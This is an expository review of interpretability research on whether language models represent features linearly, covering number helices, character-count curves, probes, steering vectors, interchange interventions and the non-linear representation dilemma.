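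The same approach had already explained the parallelograms behind word analogies, which arise when co-occurrence depends on several discrete attributes that are only weakly correlated. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from shifts to other symmetries. For example, it derives the circle of fifths in learned vectors for musical chords. These results make curves and additive attributes seem less incompatible, since training can produce both from different patterns in the same text. As with the circle that Prieto and colleagues obtained from twelve separate month features, the shape alone doesn't show how a network uses it.

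### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. In GPT-J's activations, they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a component that rises almost in a straight line. They combined these into a model of the activation vector for a number a:

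h = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …),

with one cosine and one sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that they fitted by linear regression. With a single period, the points form an ordinary helix, which goes around a circle while moving along a line.

To test the fit, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, such as a′ + b, and replaced the activation vector at that number with the fitted vector for a. They then measured how much the score of the correct answer to a + b rose. They repeated this for other tasks and with three alternatives to the helix. The table gives each method's best result across the layers, as a percentage of the best result from restoring the whole original vector:

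| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The helix captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction. It does worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks, so GPT-J probably stores information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

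The helix doesn't seem to fit just because it has many adjustable parameters. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still worked on the rest, but one fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order didn't. Removing the helix from the activations damaged the model's addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

Adding two points on a circle doesn't add the numbers that they represent. In the circle with period 10, the numbers 47 and 38 have angles of 252 and 288 degrees. The sum of their vectors has an angle of 270 degrees, which corresponds to a last digit of 7.5. The model needs the sum of the angles, 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees and gives the correct last digit, 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add angles in this way, using identities such as

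cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. GPT-J's mistakes fit this account, since more than 70 per cent of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies the cosines and sines. They also had weaker evidence for Llama, which may partly use other methods.

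At the last position, GPT-J's activations are close to a sum of three helices, for a, b and a + b. This is some evidence that curved features combine by addition. If a researcher listed only a and b as features, the circles for a + b would appear as an interaction term, like the gap between two months in the earlier example.

A single direction represents the size of a number quite well. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997. They then added positions along this line and checked whether the result was closest to the right answer. For sums up to 100, this succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The direction is therefore too imprecise for addition, despite the nearly perfect fit.

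Kantamneni and Tegmark present the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear hypothesis. Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample in their survey, along with a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. As with the stored angles described earlier, whether the helix is a counterexample depends on the choice of features. If the features are the number and its cosines and sines, their contributions add.

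*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic patterns in number representations are universal across language models, but that a linearly separable arrangement appears only with certain training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimisers. Finding a period of 10 in the activations is therefore not enough to conclude that a linear probe can read a number's last digit.

### Counting the characters in a line

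Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives words or pieces of words, not letters. To decide whether the next word fits, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the word's length.

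Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance in the averages. When the researchers removed these dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

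Gurnee and colleagues also changed the represented character count for a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. They subtracted the average vector for 42, added the average vector for another count, and left the rest of the activation vector in place. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Unlike the weekday intervention, this one relies on the count's contribution being at least roughly additive. However, they describe it for only one prompt, and later layers may still work with a slightly wrong vector.

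The curve has several dimensions partly because of the comparison that the model has to make. Attention compares vectors by dot products. If the count i and the line width k each lay along a line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps rising as either grows and doesn't show when they are close. Suppose instead that each number is an angle on a circle, with θ degrees per character. After a rotation by e characters, the dot product is

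cos((k − i − e)θ),

which is highest when the line has e characters left.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar with the real curves. One head's weights twist the character-count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to an earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. A single such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a curve with a distinct point for each number of characters left.

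Extra dimensions also improve resolution. To keep 150 counts far enough apart along a line, the model would need vectors of very different lengths, and normalisation would remove most of the differences in length. Giving every count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions. A rippled curve in six dimensions is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones mostly distinct. In a simulation, points on a sphere that attracted their neighbours and repelled all others settled into similar ripples.

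In the first layer, each of the important attention heads writes almost along a straight line, and the model forms the curve by adding their outputs. Heads in the next layer refine the curve.

The final decision about whether to break the line uses two curves, one for the characters left and one for the length of the next word. They lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and bend only moderately. Gurnee and colleagues added the average vectors for each pair of values and found that a flat boundary separated the pairs where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Constructing the points this way assumes that the two features add. The same boundary worked fairly well on real activations, where it correctly ranked a case with a line break against one without 91 per cent of the time.

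The character count can be described as one continuous variable or as ten discrete features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and about two are active at a time. Together they closely reconstruct the curve. An automatic search produced the discrete description, and Gurnee and colleagues doubt that they would have found the mechanism without it. But the discrete description breaks a single rotation into many separate interactions between features, which makes the computation look more complicated than it is.

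Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, which eases the concern that larger autoencoders might use more and more directions for one curve. Some features did split further, however. Of three features for roughly 20 to 45 characters, one was active for all line widths, one mainly for long lines, and one mainly near the end of the line. The count's contribution may depend partly on the line width, which would be an interaction, or the model may have extra features for certain combinations of the two.

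The finding has led to work on other models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* studies a small transformer trained to break lines. The curve emerged suddenly, at the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the curve's subspace had no effect early in training but became increasingly harmful as the curve formed. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for similar curves in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. They found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

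### Distance along a curve

If a model stores a concept on a curve, the distance between two points may reflect how different their values are for the model. Modell and colleagues give conditions under which this holds. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates with the number of days between them. Each value has a vector of length 1, and a separate factor scales that vector according to how strongly the feature is present.

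Their first assumption is that the correspondence between values and vectors is one-to-one and continuous, so a range of values becomes a curve and a cycle becomes a loop. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between their vectors depends only on the distance d between the values, through a function g(d²) that decreases near zero.

The main result follows from the geometry of short steps. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small d, the similarity is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero and is negative. The distance between the vectors is therefore approximately

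√(−2g′(0)) · d.

Because the factor in front of d is the same everywhere on the curve, adding up many short steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the values. The straight-line distance between two points far apart along the curve needn't be, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on twentieth-century years in GPT-2. For dates, the correlation between distance along the curve and the number of days between two dates was 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones.

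The fit became much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910, which is plausible for a model trained mostly on recent text. But they chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

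The method also requires a reasonable guess about the distances, which would be hard to make for emotions, for example. For the text embeddings, Modell and colleagues had to keep only a few principal components to get a good match, although the others also seemed to contain structure. As the earlier argument about coordinates implies, an invertible linear map can change distances along a curve, so findings about distances are less robust than findings about the order of the points or whether the curve is a loop, which such a map preserves.

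Modell and colleagues also suggest that a curve might bend through more dimensions than its shape requires because this makes more functions of a quantity linearly decodable. If a model stores a quantity z along a line, later layers can compute only multiples of z with a weighted sum. If it instead stores z along a curve with coordinates proportional to z, z² and z³, they can compute any cubic function of z with a weighted sum.

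### Evidence for stronger non-linearity

None of these studies directly measured how a curve interacts with the rest of the activation vector. Most other findings from 2026 that might seem to show a failure of addition have another explanation.

According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), curvature helps explain why larger sparse autoencoders stop improving. An autoencoder's active directions can reconstruct only a flat piece of a curved shape at a time. If the shape has d intrinsic dimensions, matching its curvature as well may take up to d + d(d + 1)/2 directions. For d = 15 this is 135, far more than the 50 active in the autoencoders in question. Curved features could therefore account for some of the error that Engels and colleagues labelled nonlinear, even if those features combine by addition.

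*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined cases where researchers could steer a model towards an answer but could not read the answer from its middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to earlier activations. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of ten such cases. The paper attributes this to a non-linear code, but this comparison did not include a trained linear probe. The tuned version of the lens could only rescale and shift each entry of the activation vector, so a linear probe that combined entries might have succeeded too. Without a control for memorisation, the non-linear probe would have falsely appeared to find object colours in all six models.

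A third finding concerns Othello-GPT, whose board state was an early success for linear probes. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe with one vector rₛ for each square and one vector f for each of its possible states: mine, yours or empty. It represents the board as a sum of outer products,

r₁f₁ᵀ + r₂f₂ᵀ + … + r₆₄f₆₄ᵀ,

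where f₁ is the vector for the state of square 1, and so on. The probe was 99 per cent accurate, and the researchers could change the model's predicted moves by swapping one of these products for another. They suggest that the directions found by linear probes may be projections of a richer structure.

Square and state combine by multiplication here, but the code is still additive if the features are statements such as "square 12 is mine". Each statement contributes a fixed matrix, which a linear map connects to the activation vector. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg changed the states of several squares at once by adding the separate changes.

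The evidence for the factored structure itself is modest. The factored probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. But the linear probes need only two directions per square, rather than three, to distinguish three states. That would reduce them to 65,536 parameters, making the factored probe only about 14 per cent smaller.

The strongest candidate comes from a vision model, DINOv2-Large. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) examined how the model represents which features, such as red and square, belong to the same object. The paper trained probes on the model's summary vector for an image. A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of entries, did almost as well as a neural network with 3 million parameters. The paper concludes that most of the decodable information about objects is quadratic, and that more complicated combinations of entries add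 little.

This would limit linear decoding, but having to multiply features to decode them doesn't by itself show that the model stores them non-additively. In Othello-GPT, a probe has to multiply two additive features to recover whether a disc is black or white. DINOv2 could likewise add one vector for each object and still be hard to decode linearly because the vectors interfere. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to measure how the activation vector changes when the same object appears alongside different objects.

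## What interventions can and cannot show

A probe can find a feature that the network never uses. Suppose we add a third entry to code A that copies the question attribute, but no later layer uses this entry. A probe on it would identify questions perfectly, but changing it would not affect the output. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers intervene by changing the activation vector during a run and observing the output.

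*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use this information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. An intervention directly tests whether the system uses the information, and it can also create the errors that the third condition requires. If we write "question" into the vector while the network reads a statement, the network should respond as it would to a question.

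None of these conditions involves addition, so a network may use a feature that it stores non-additively. How much an intervention shows about addition depends on what the researcher changes and how strictly they check the result.

### Adding a direction

The simplest intervention is activation addition, often called steering. A researcher runs the network on questions and on statements, averages the activation vectors for each group at one layer, and subtracts the statement average from the question average to get a steering vector s. While the network processes a new statement, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αs, where α sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers run. If the network now treats the statement as a question, it uses something that lies at least partly along s.

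It is tempting to conclude that the network itself stores the question attribute by adding s. Code B shows why this doesn't follow. If all four kinds of sentence are equally common, the steering vector is (−1.5, 1.5) for the question attribute and (0.5, 0.5) for the past tense. Suppose the later layers read code B with the linear probes described earlier. They classify a sentence as past tense if the two entries add up to more than 1.5, and as a question if the second entry is larger than the first. Steering at strength 1 then has these effects:

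| Original sentence | Vector added | New vector | How later layers read it | Code B's own vector for that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present statement (1, 0) | Question | (−0.5, 1.5) | Present question | (0, 1) |
| Past statement (2, 0) | Question | (0.5, 1.5) | Past question | (0, 2) |
| Present statement (1, 0) | Past tense | (1.5, 0.5) | Past statement | (2, 0) |
| Present question (0, 1) | Past tense | (0.5, 1.5) | Past question | (0, 2) |

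All four edits work at the same strength and without side effects, but none produces the vector that code B uses for the intended sentence. As with the transfer tests for probes, h only has to end up on the right side of each boundary, so the edits' success doesn't show that the real displacement is the same in every context.

A stricter test would use several contexts and one fixed strength, and would compare h + s with the activation vector for the matching real sentence, or at least compare the full output probabilities. A failure would still be hard to interpret, because steering can fail even when the code is additive. For example, if a trait has strength 0.2 in one input and 0.8 in another, adding the same vector to both cannot bring both to exactly 1.

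### Copying part of one run into another

An interchange intervention copies part of an activation vector from one run into another. Researchers use it to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For example, in the indirect object identification task, a language model should complete "Ana and Tom found a map. Tom gave it to" with "Ana". A simple algorithm first records the order of the names, which is ABBA if the second name is repeated, as it is here, and ABAB if the first name is. It then answers with the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB.

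To test whether a model has a variable for the order, we need a second sentence with the other order, such as "Lea and Max found a key. Lea gave it to". If we give the algorithm the order from this sentence but keep the names from the first, it answers "Tom". We then copy the corresponding part of the model's activation vector from the second run into the first and check whether the model also answers "Tom". This isn't the answer to either original sentence, so the model can't produce it just by repeating an answer copied from the second run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of test pairs for which the model's most probable answer matches the algorithm's.

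The researcher still has to find the part of the vector to copy. Distributed alignment search learns it in the form of a rotation, Q. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of coordinates, k, and then repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Multiply both activation vectors by Q.
2. Replace k coordinates of the first rotated vector with those of the second.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of Q, put it back into the first run, and let the network finish.
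4. Adjust Q by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable, without changing the network's own weights.

The final score comes from pairs that the researcher did not use to learn Q.

A high score with a rotation shows more than a probe does, because the network must respond to the contents of a linear subspace as if they were the variable, even when those contents come from another input. The variable may have several dimensions and may follow a curve within the subspace, as in the interventions on weekday circles.

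But this test doesn't establish addition either. As in the nearest-neighbour test, a rotation can separate the sum of code B's two entries from their difference (the second minus the first). Suppose we copy the difference from a past-tense question, (0, 2), into a present-tense statement, (1, 0). The new vector has a sum of 1 and a difference of 2, so it is (−0.5, 1.5). The later layers treat this as a present-tense question, which is what the algorithm prescribes. The same procedure works for every other pair, so code B reaches 100 per cent interchange accuracy. The copied difference also depends on the tense of the sentence it came from, but the later layers use only its sign.

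An intervention may succeed through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. For example, the first entry of a vector might always be 0 in ordinary runs, although a later layer would output "question" if that entry exceeded 0.25. The second entry might be 1 for questions and 0 for statements, but no later layer uses it. If we copy the component along (1, 1) from a question into a statement, the statement's vector changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the network outputs "question". Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called results of this kind "interpretability illusions". Other researchers replied that the problem may lie in particular ways of evaluating interventions and depends on how one defines causality.

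### Matching any network to any algorithm

An alignment map can be any invertible function, such as a rotation, that takes activation vectors to coordinates for an algorithm's variables. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the two have matching effects, and the alignment map doesn't have to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test trivial. If a network solves a task, then some alignment map matches it perfectly to any algorithm for that task, for all interventions that copy values from other runs. The theorem has five conditions:

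- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- The network is injective from input to activations at every layer, so two different inputs never produce the same activation vector.
- It is strictly surjective from activations to answers at every layer. For each possible answer, some activation vector makes that answer more probable than all others.
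- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network already gives the right answers without interventions.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random initial weights are almost certainly injective, if we ignore rounding error. Surjectivity can fail in theory when activation vectors have too few dimensions for the vocabulary, but earlier research found that language models can produce nearly all words in practice.

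The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Since every input has its own activation vector, the map can send each vector to a new one in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

Suppose we copy a coordinate from one input's vector into another's. In the mixed vector, the copied coordinate identifies one input and the rest identify the other. If the network never produces this vector by itself, we are still free to choose which activation vector it maps back to. The algorithm specifies an answer for the mixed vector, and surjectivity guarantees that some activation vector produces that answer, so the proof maps the mixed vector to that activation vector. There are enough suitable activation vectors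 to give each mixed vector its own, so the map stays invertible.

The map is therefore a lookup table with the algorithm's answers built in. The network contributes only a distinct vector for each input and a way to produce each answer. The fifth condition is necessary because the map can't correct ordinary runs. Applying the map and then its inverse, with no change in between, returns the original h.

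A rotation has much less freedom. In 16 dimensions, it has only 120 free parameters, and it must apply the same linear rule to every input. Rotations can fail, as they did for the smallest recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues tested.

### Perfect scores from random networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find one. For the non-linear maps, they used reversible neural networks, which have exact inverses.

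The first task was hierarchical equality. The input is four short vectors, and the answer is "yes" if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. A small trained network with three layers of 16 neurons was more than 99 per cent accurate. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. Interchange accuracy for this algorithm was close to perfect in all three layers with the non-linear map, but dropped substantially in the third layer with a rotation. The rotation result alone might suggest that the third layer no longer stored the equalities, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map.

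In a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, since the task has only two answers. But an algorithm that copies the first of the four vectors stayed near 50 per cent with every map, probably because the non-linear map was too small to find the match.

The second task was indirect object identification, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160 million and 410 million parameter models learn it. Yet interchange accuracy with a non-linear map at the middle layer was 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size. It was lower for the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, perhaps because their activation vectors all point in similar directions late in training.

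A random model that cannot do the task can still have perfect interchange accuracy, because this metric measures the model's answers after an intervention. In that case, the map has learned which activation vectors make the model output each name, so the score provides no information about an algorithm inside the model.

This leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another way, but if they allow any map, they can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. They have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be between these extremes.

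### Restricting the map

Probing faced a similar problem, since a large probe can learn a task by itself. Researchers can borrow some of the same remedies here by testing the map on arbitrary labels or an untrained network, or by reporting the simplest map that works instead of a single score.

Results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model show why the simplest map, a rotation, is informative. The model begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and the rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Training therefore made the variable much easier to recover with a linear map. Sutter and colleagues say that this makes the linear hypothesis intuitively more attractive here, but that they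 can't justify the intuition formally. The rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

Searching only over linear maps isn't a completely circular test of linear representation, because the search can fail. If a rotation works in a trained network but not in an untrained copy, this is evidence that the trained network uses a linear subspace. It would be circular to conclude from a failed rotation that the variable isn't there.

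Another remedy is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, interchange accuracy was low. The map had apparently memorised how to produce particular names. But new test examples aren't enough by themselves. The random network's score of over 80 per cent on hierarchical equality also came from held-out examples. A flexible map can learn a general rule, such as how to check two vectors for equality, so a generalisation test works best together with an untrained control.

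Geiger and colleagues accept that any invertible map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such match is explanatory. Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches. It has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches, but that pair matches exactly when the two stored values agree. A non-linear map can therefore match the circuit to the algorithm that computes both equalities. But an intervention that changes only whether the second pair matches must set the new final answer according to whether the first pair matches, much as finding the question attribute in code C requires comparing two entries.

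Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should also predict what a system does with inputs that nobody has tried. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two separate equalities, the child should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. Jing Huang and colleagues found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

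Geiger and colleagues also say that the contrived maps in the theorem are hard to learn in practice, even with multi-layer reversible networks. This fits the results for the algorithm that copies the first vector. It doesn't fit the results for indirect object identification, where the search found perfect maps for random models.

A third proposal is to keep edited vectors close to those the network produces naturally. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) suggest using positions along curves or surfaces fitted to real activations as the units of causal analysis. This would block the step in the proof that sends mixed vectors to arbitrary places. But researchers would need to know the shape first, and so far they have mostly fitted such shapes to concepts with an obvious order.

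### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved paths through the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activation vectors at layer 28 for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the model's activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the output probabilities at each step.

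Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight path, probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. Some straight paths also had a clear off-target effect near the middle, where unrelated words together became more probable than any single valid answer.

To measure such effects, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. The first two numeric columns below give the average distance from this curve during steering (lower is better). They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the outputs along the second curve. The last two columns show how closely these activations, and a straight path, followed the original activation curve (R²).

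| Task | Output distance, straight path | Output distance, curved path | Match to curve, straight path | Match to curve, reverse search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On average, the curved path kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal. The approach also worked in two dimensions. After the model learned from its prompt how arbitrary words were arranged on a 5-by-5 grid, steering along a fitted surface could change the horizontal position with little effect on the vertical position.

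These results show that steering along a straight line between distant values works poorly, but they don't show that the code is non-linear. Suppose each day of the week had its own direction, at right angles to the others, which is about the simplest linear code possible. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be half of each, with no Tuesday or Wednesday in it, so we would expect the outputs to jump here too. A curve fitted through all seven days would give a smooth transition, because it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The reverse search would also lead back to the vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, because these produce the required outputs.

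The comparison also does not test whether the weekday's contribution is added to the rest of the activation vector. At each step, the researchers replaced the activation with a point on the path instead of adding a displacement to it. A direct test would take the displacement from Monday to Thursday in one context and add it to activations in other contexts.

### When the mean and the spread interact

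In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) did test addition. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so its activations must reflect both the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ.

They first tried to steer the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. The steering vector was the average activation for a mean of 700 minus the average for a mean of 300, and they added half of it. The predicted mean moved to 500, but the spread became much larger than 100. Steering along a curve fitted through the intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. A straight path based on probe weights also distorted the predictions. A curved version of the probe method did better, but only for means between about 300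 and 500.

For the test of addition, they fitted one curve to activations with different means at a spread of 100, and another to activations with different spreads at a mean of 500. If mean and spread add, then

h(μ, σ) = h(500, 100) + [h(μ, 100) − h(500, 100)] + [h(500, σ) − h(500, 100)],

where each h is an average activation vector. The predicted vectors clearly missed the real ones. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the mean and the spread may interact. This is more relevant to the linear hypothesis than any comparison of steering paths, although they show the mismatch only in a plot and don't measure its size.

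The result also depends on taking the mean and the spread as the features. The log-probability of a number x under a normal distribution is

constant + (μ/σ²)x − x²/(2σ²),

where the constant doesn't depend on x. Apart from normalisation, a language model's log-probabilities are linear functions of its last activation vector, up to a shared constant. A model could therefore produce normal distributions by storing μ/σ² and 1/σ² along two directions and adding them. A researcher who tested μ and σ would still find an interaction. Raising the mean from 500 to 600 adds 0.01 to μ/σ² when the spread is 100, but only 0.0025 when it is 200.

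This can't fully explain the results, because in such a code the midpoint between means of 300 and 700 would have a spread of exactly 100. Researchers could still test this alternative by repeating the prediction with μ/σ² and 1/σ² as the features and checking whether the error disappears.

### Behaviours without an obvious order

Weekdays and means have a known order, but most behaviours people want to steer don't. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the curves from examples. Their method calculates new coordinates from quadratic or cubic combinations of an activation vector's entries and adds a fixed vector in those coordinates. It then converts the result approximately back to the original space and restores whatever the new coordinates left out. The size and direction of the change in the original space depend on the starting point.

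They compared this with adding an ordinary difference of averages in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For the first four behaviours in the table, the models chose between two answers, and the numbers are the increase in the probability of the target answer. For the other four, another language model scored the trait in free-form responses from 0 to 100, and the numbers are the increase in this score. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

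| Behaviour | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
| Self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

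The curved method did better in ten of the 16 comparisons and worse in five, with one tie. Raval and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent, but on Llama each method did better four times. The scores measure only the target behaviour, so they don't show whether curved steering has fewer off-target effects, which was its main advantage for weekdays and normal distributions.

Even if a method that adapts to each input clearly outperforms one that doesn't, that is weak evidence for a non-linear code, because adapting helps with linear codes too. An adaptive method can add more of a trait to inputs that have less of it.

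To get more direct evidence of curvature, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations and compared distances along the learned surface with straight-line distances between the autoencoders' internal codes. They treat any ratio other than 1 between these distances as evidence against linearity. But the scale of an autoencoder's internal code is arbitrary, so a decoder that doubled all distances would give a ratio of 2 even for flat data.

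They also divided activations for the corrigible behaviour into clusters and found that each cluster had a different best steering direction. The displacement therefore varies with the starting point, which could be a sign of interactions. But this can also happen in an additive code, because clusters group inputs that happen to be unusual in the same way. The average displacement from such a cluster to its matching examples will partly point back towards the overall average.

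### The search for a non-linear causal variable

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no pretrained large language model was known to realise a causal variable through a non-linear representation. A causal variable here is part of the model's algorithm, so changing it changes the output accordingly. They kept the statement in a later version that cites research from 2026. They knew of the onion codes in small recurrent networks and the weekday circles in language models, but they count the circles as multidimensional linear features.

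The 2026 steering studies don't provide a clear counterexample. The curves for weekdays, months, letters and ages fit within a 64-dimensional subspace, so they may also be multidimensional linear features. *Curveball Steering* doesn't identify a variable in an algorithm. Non-linear maps matched an algorithm perfectly to pretrained Pythia models, but they matched it just as well to random ones.

The best candidate for a counterexample is the interaction between mean and spread in Llama-3.2-1B. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that a non-linear map lets them change the mean without affecting the spread, and that no linear subspace does. The map would also have to work for new combinations of mean and spread and fail on an untrained copy of the model. Researchers would also have to rule out that a simple redescription, such as using μ/σ², makes the structure linear, as a redescription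 did for Othello-GPT's board.

The lack of a known counterexample to linear feature structure is only modest evidence that none exists. Geiger and colleagues list studies that located causal variables for arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment, syntax and several other tasks, and all of these studies assumed linear maps would be enough. Such a search can show that a variable is linear, but if it fails, researchers can't tell whether the variable is non-linear or absent.
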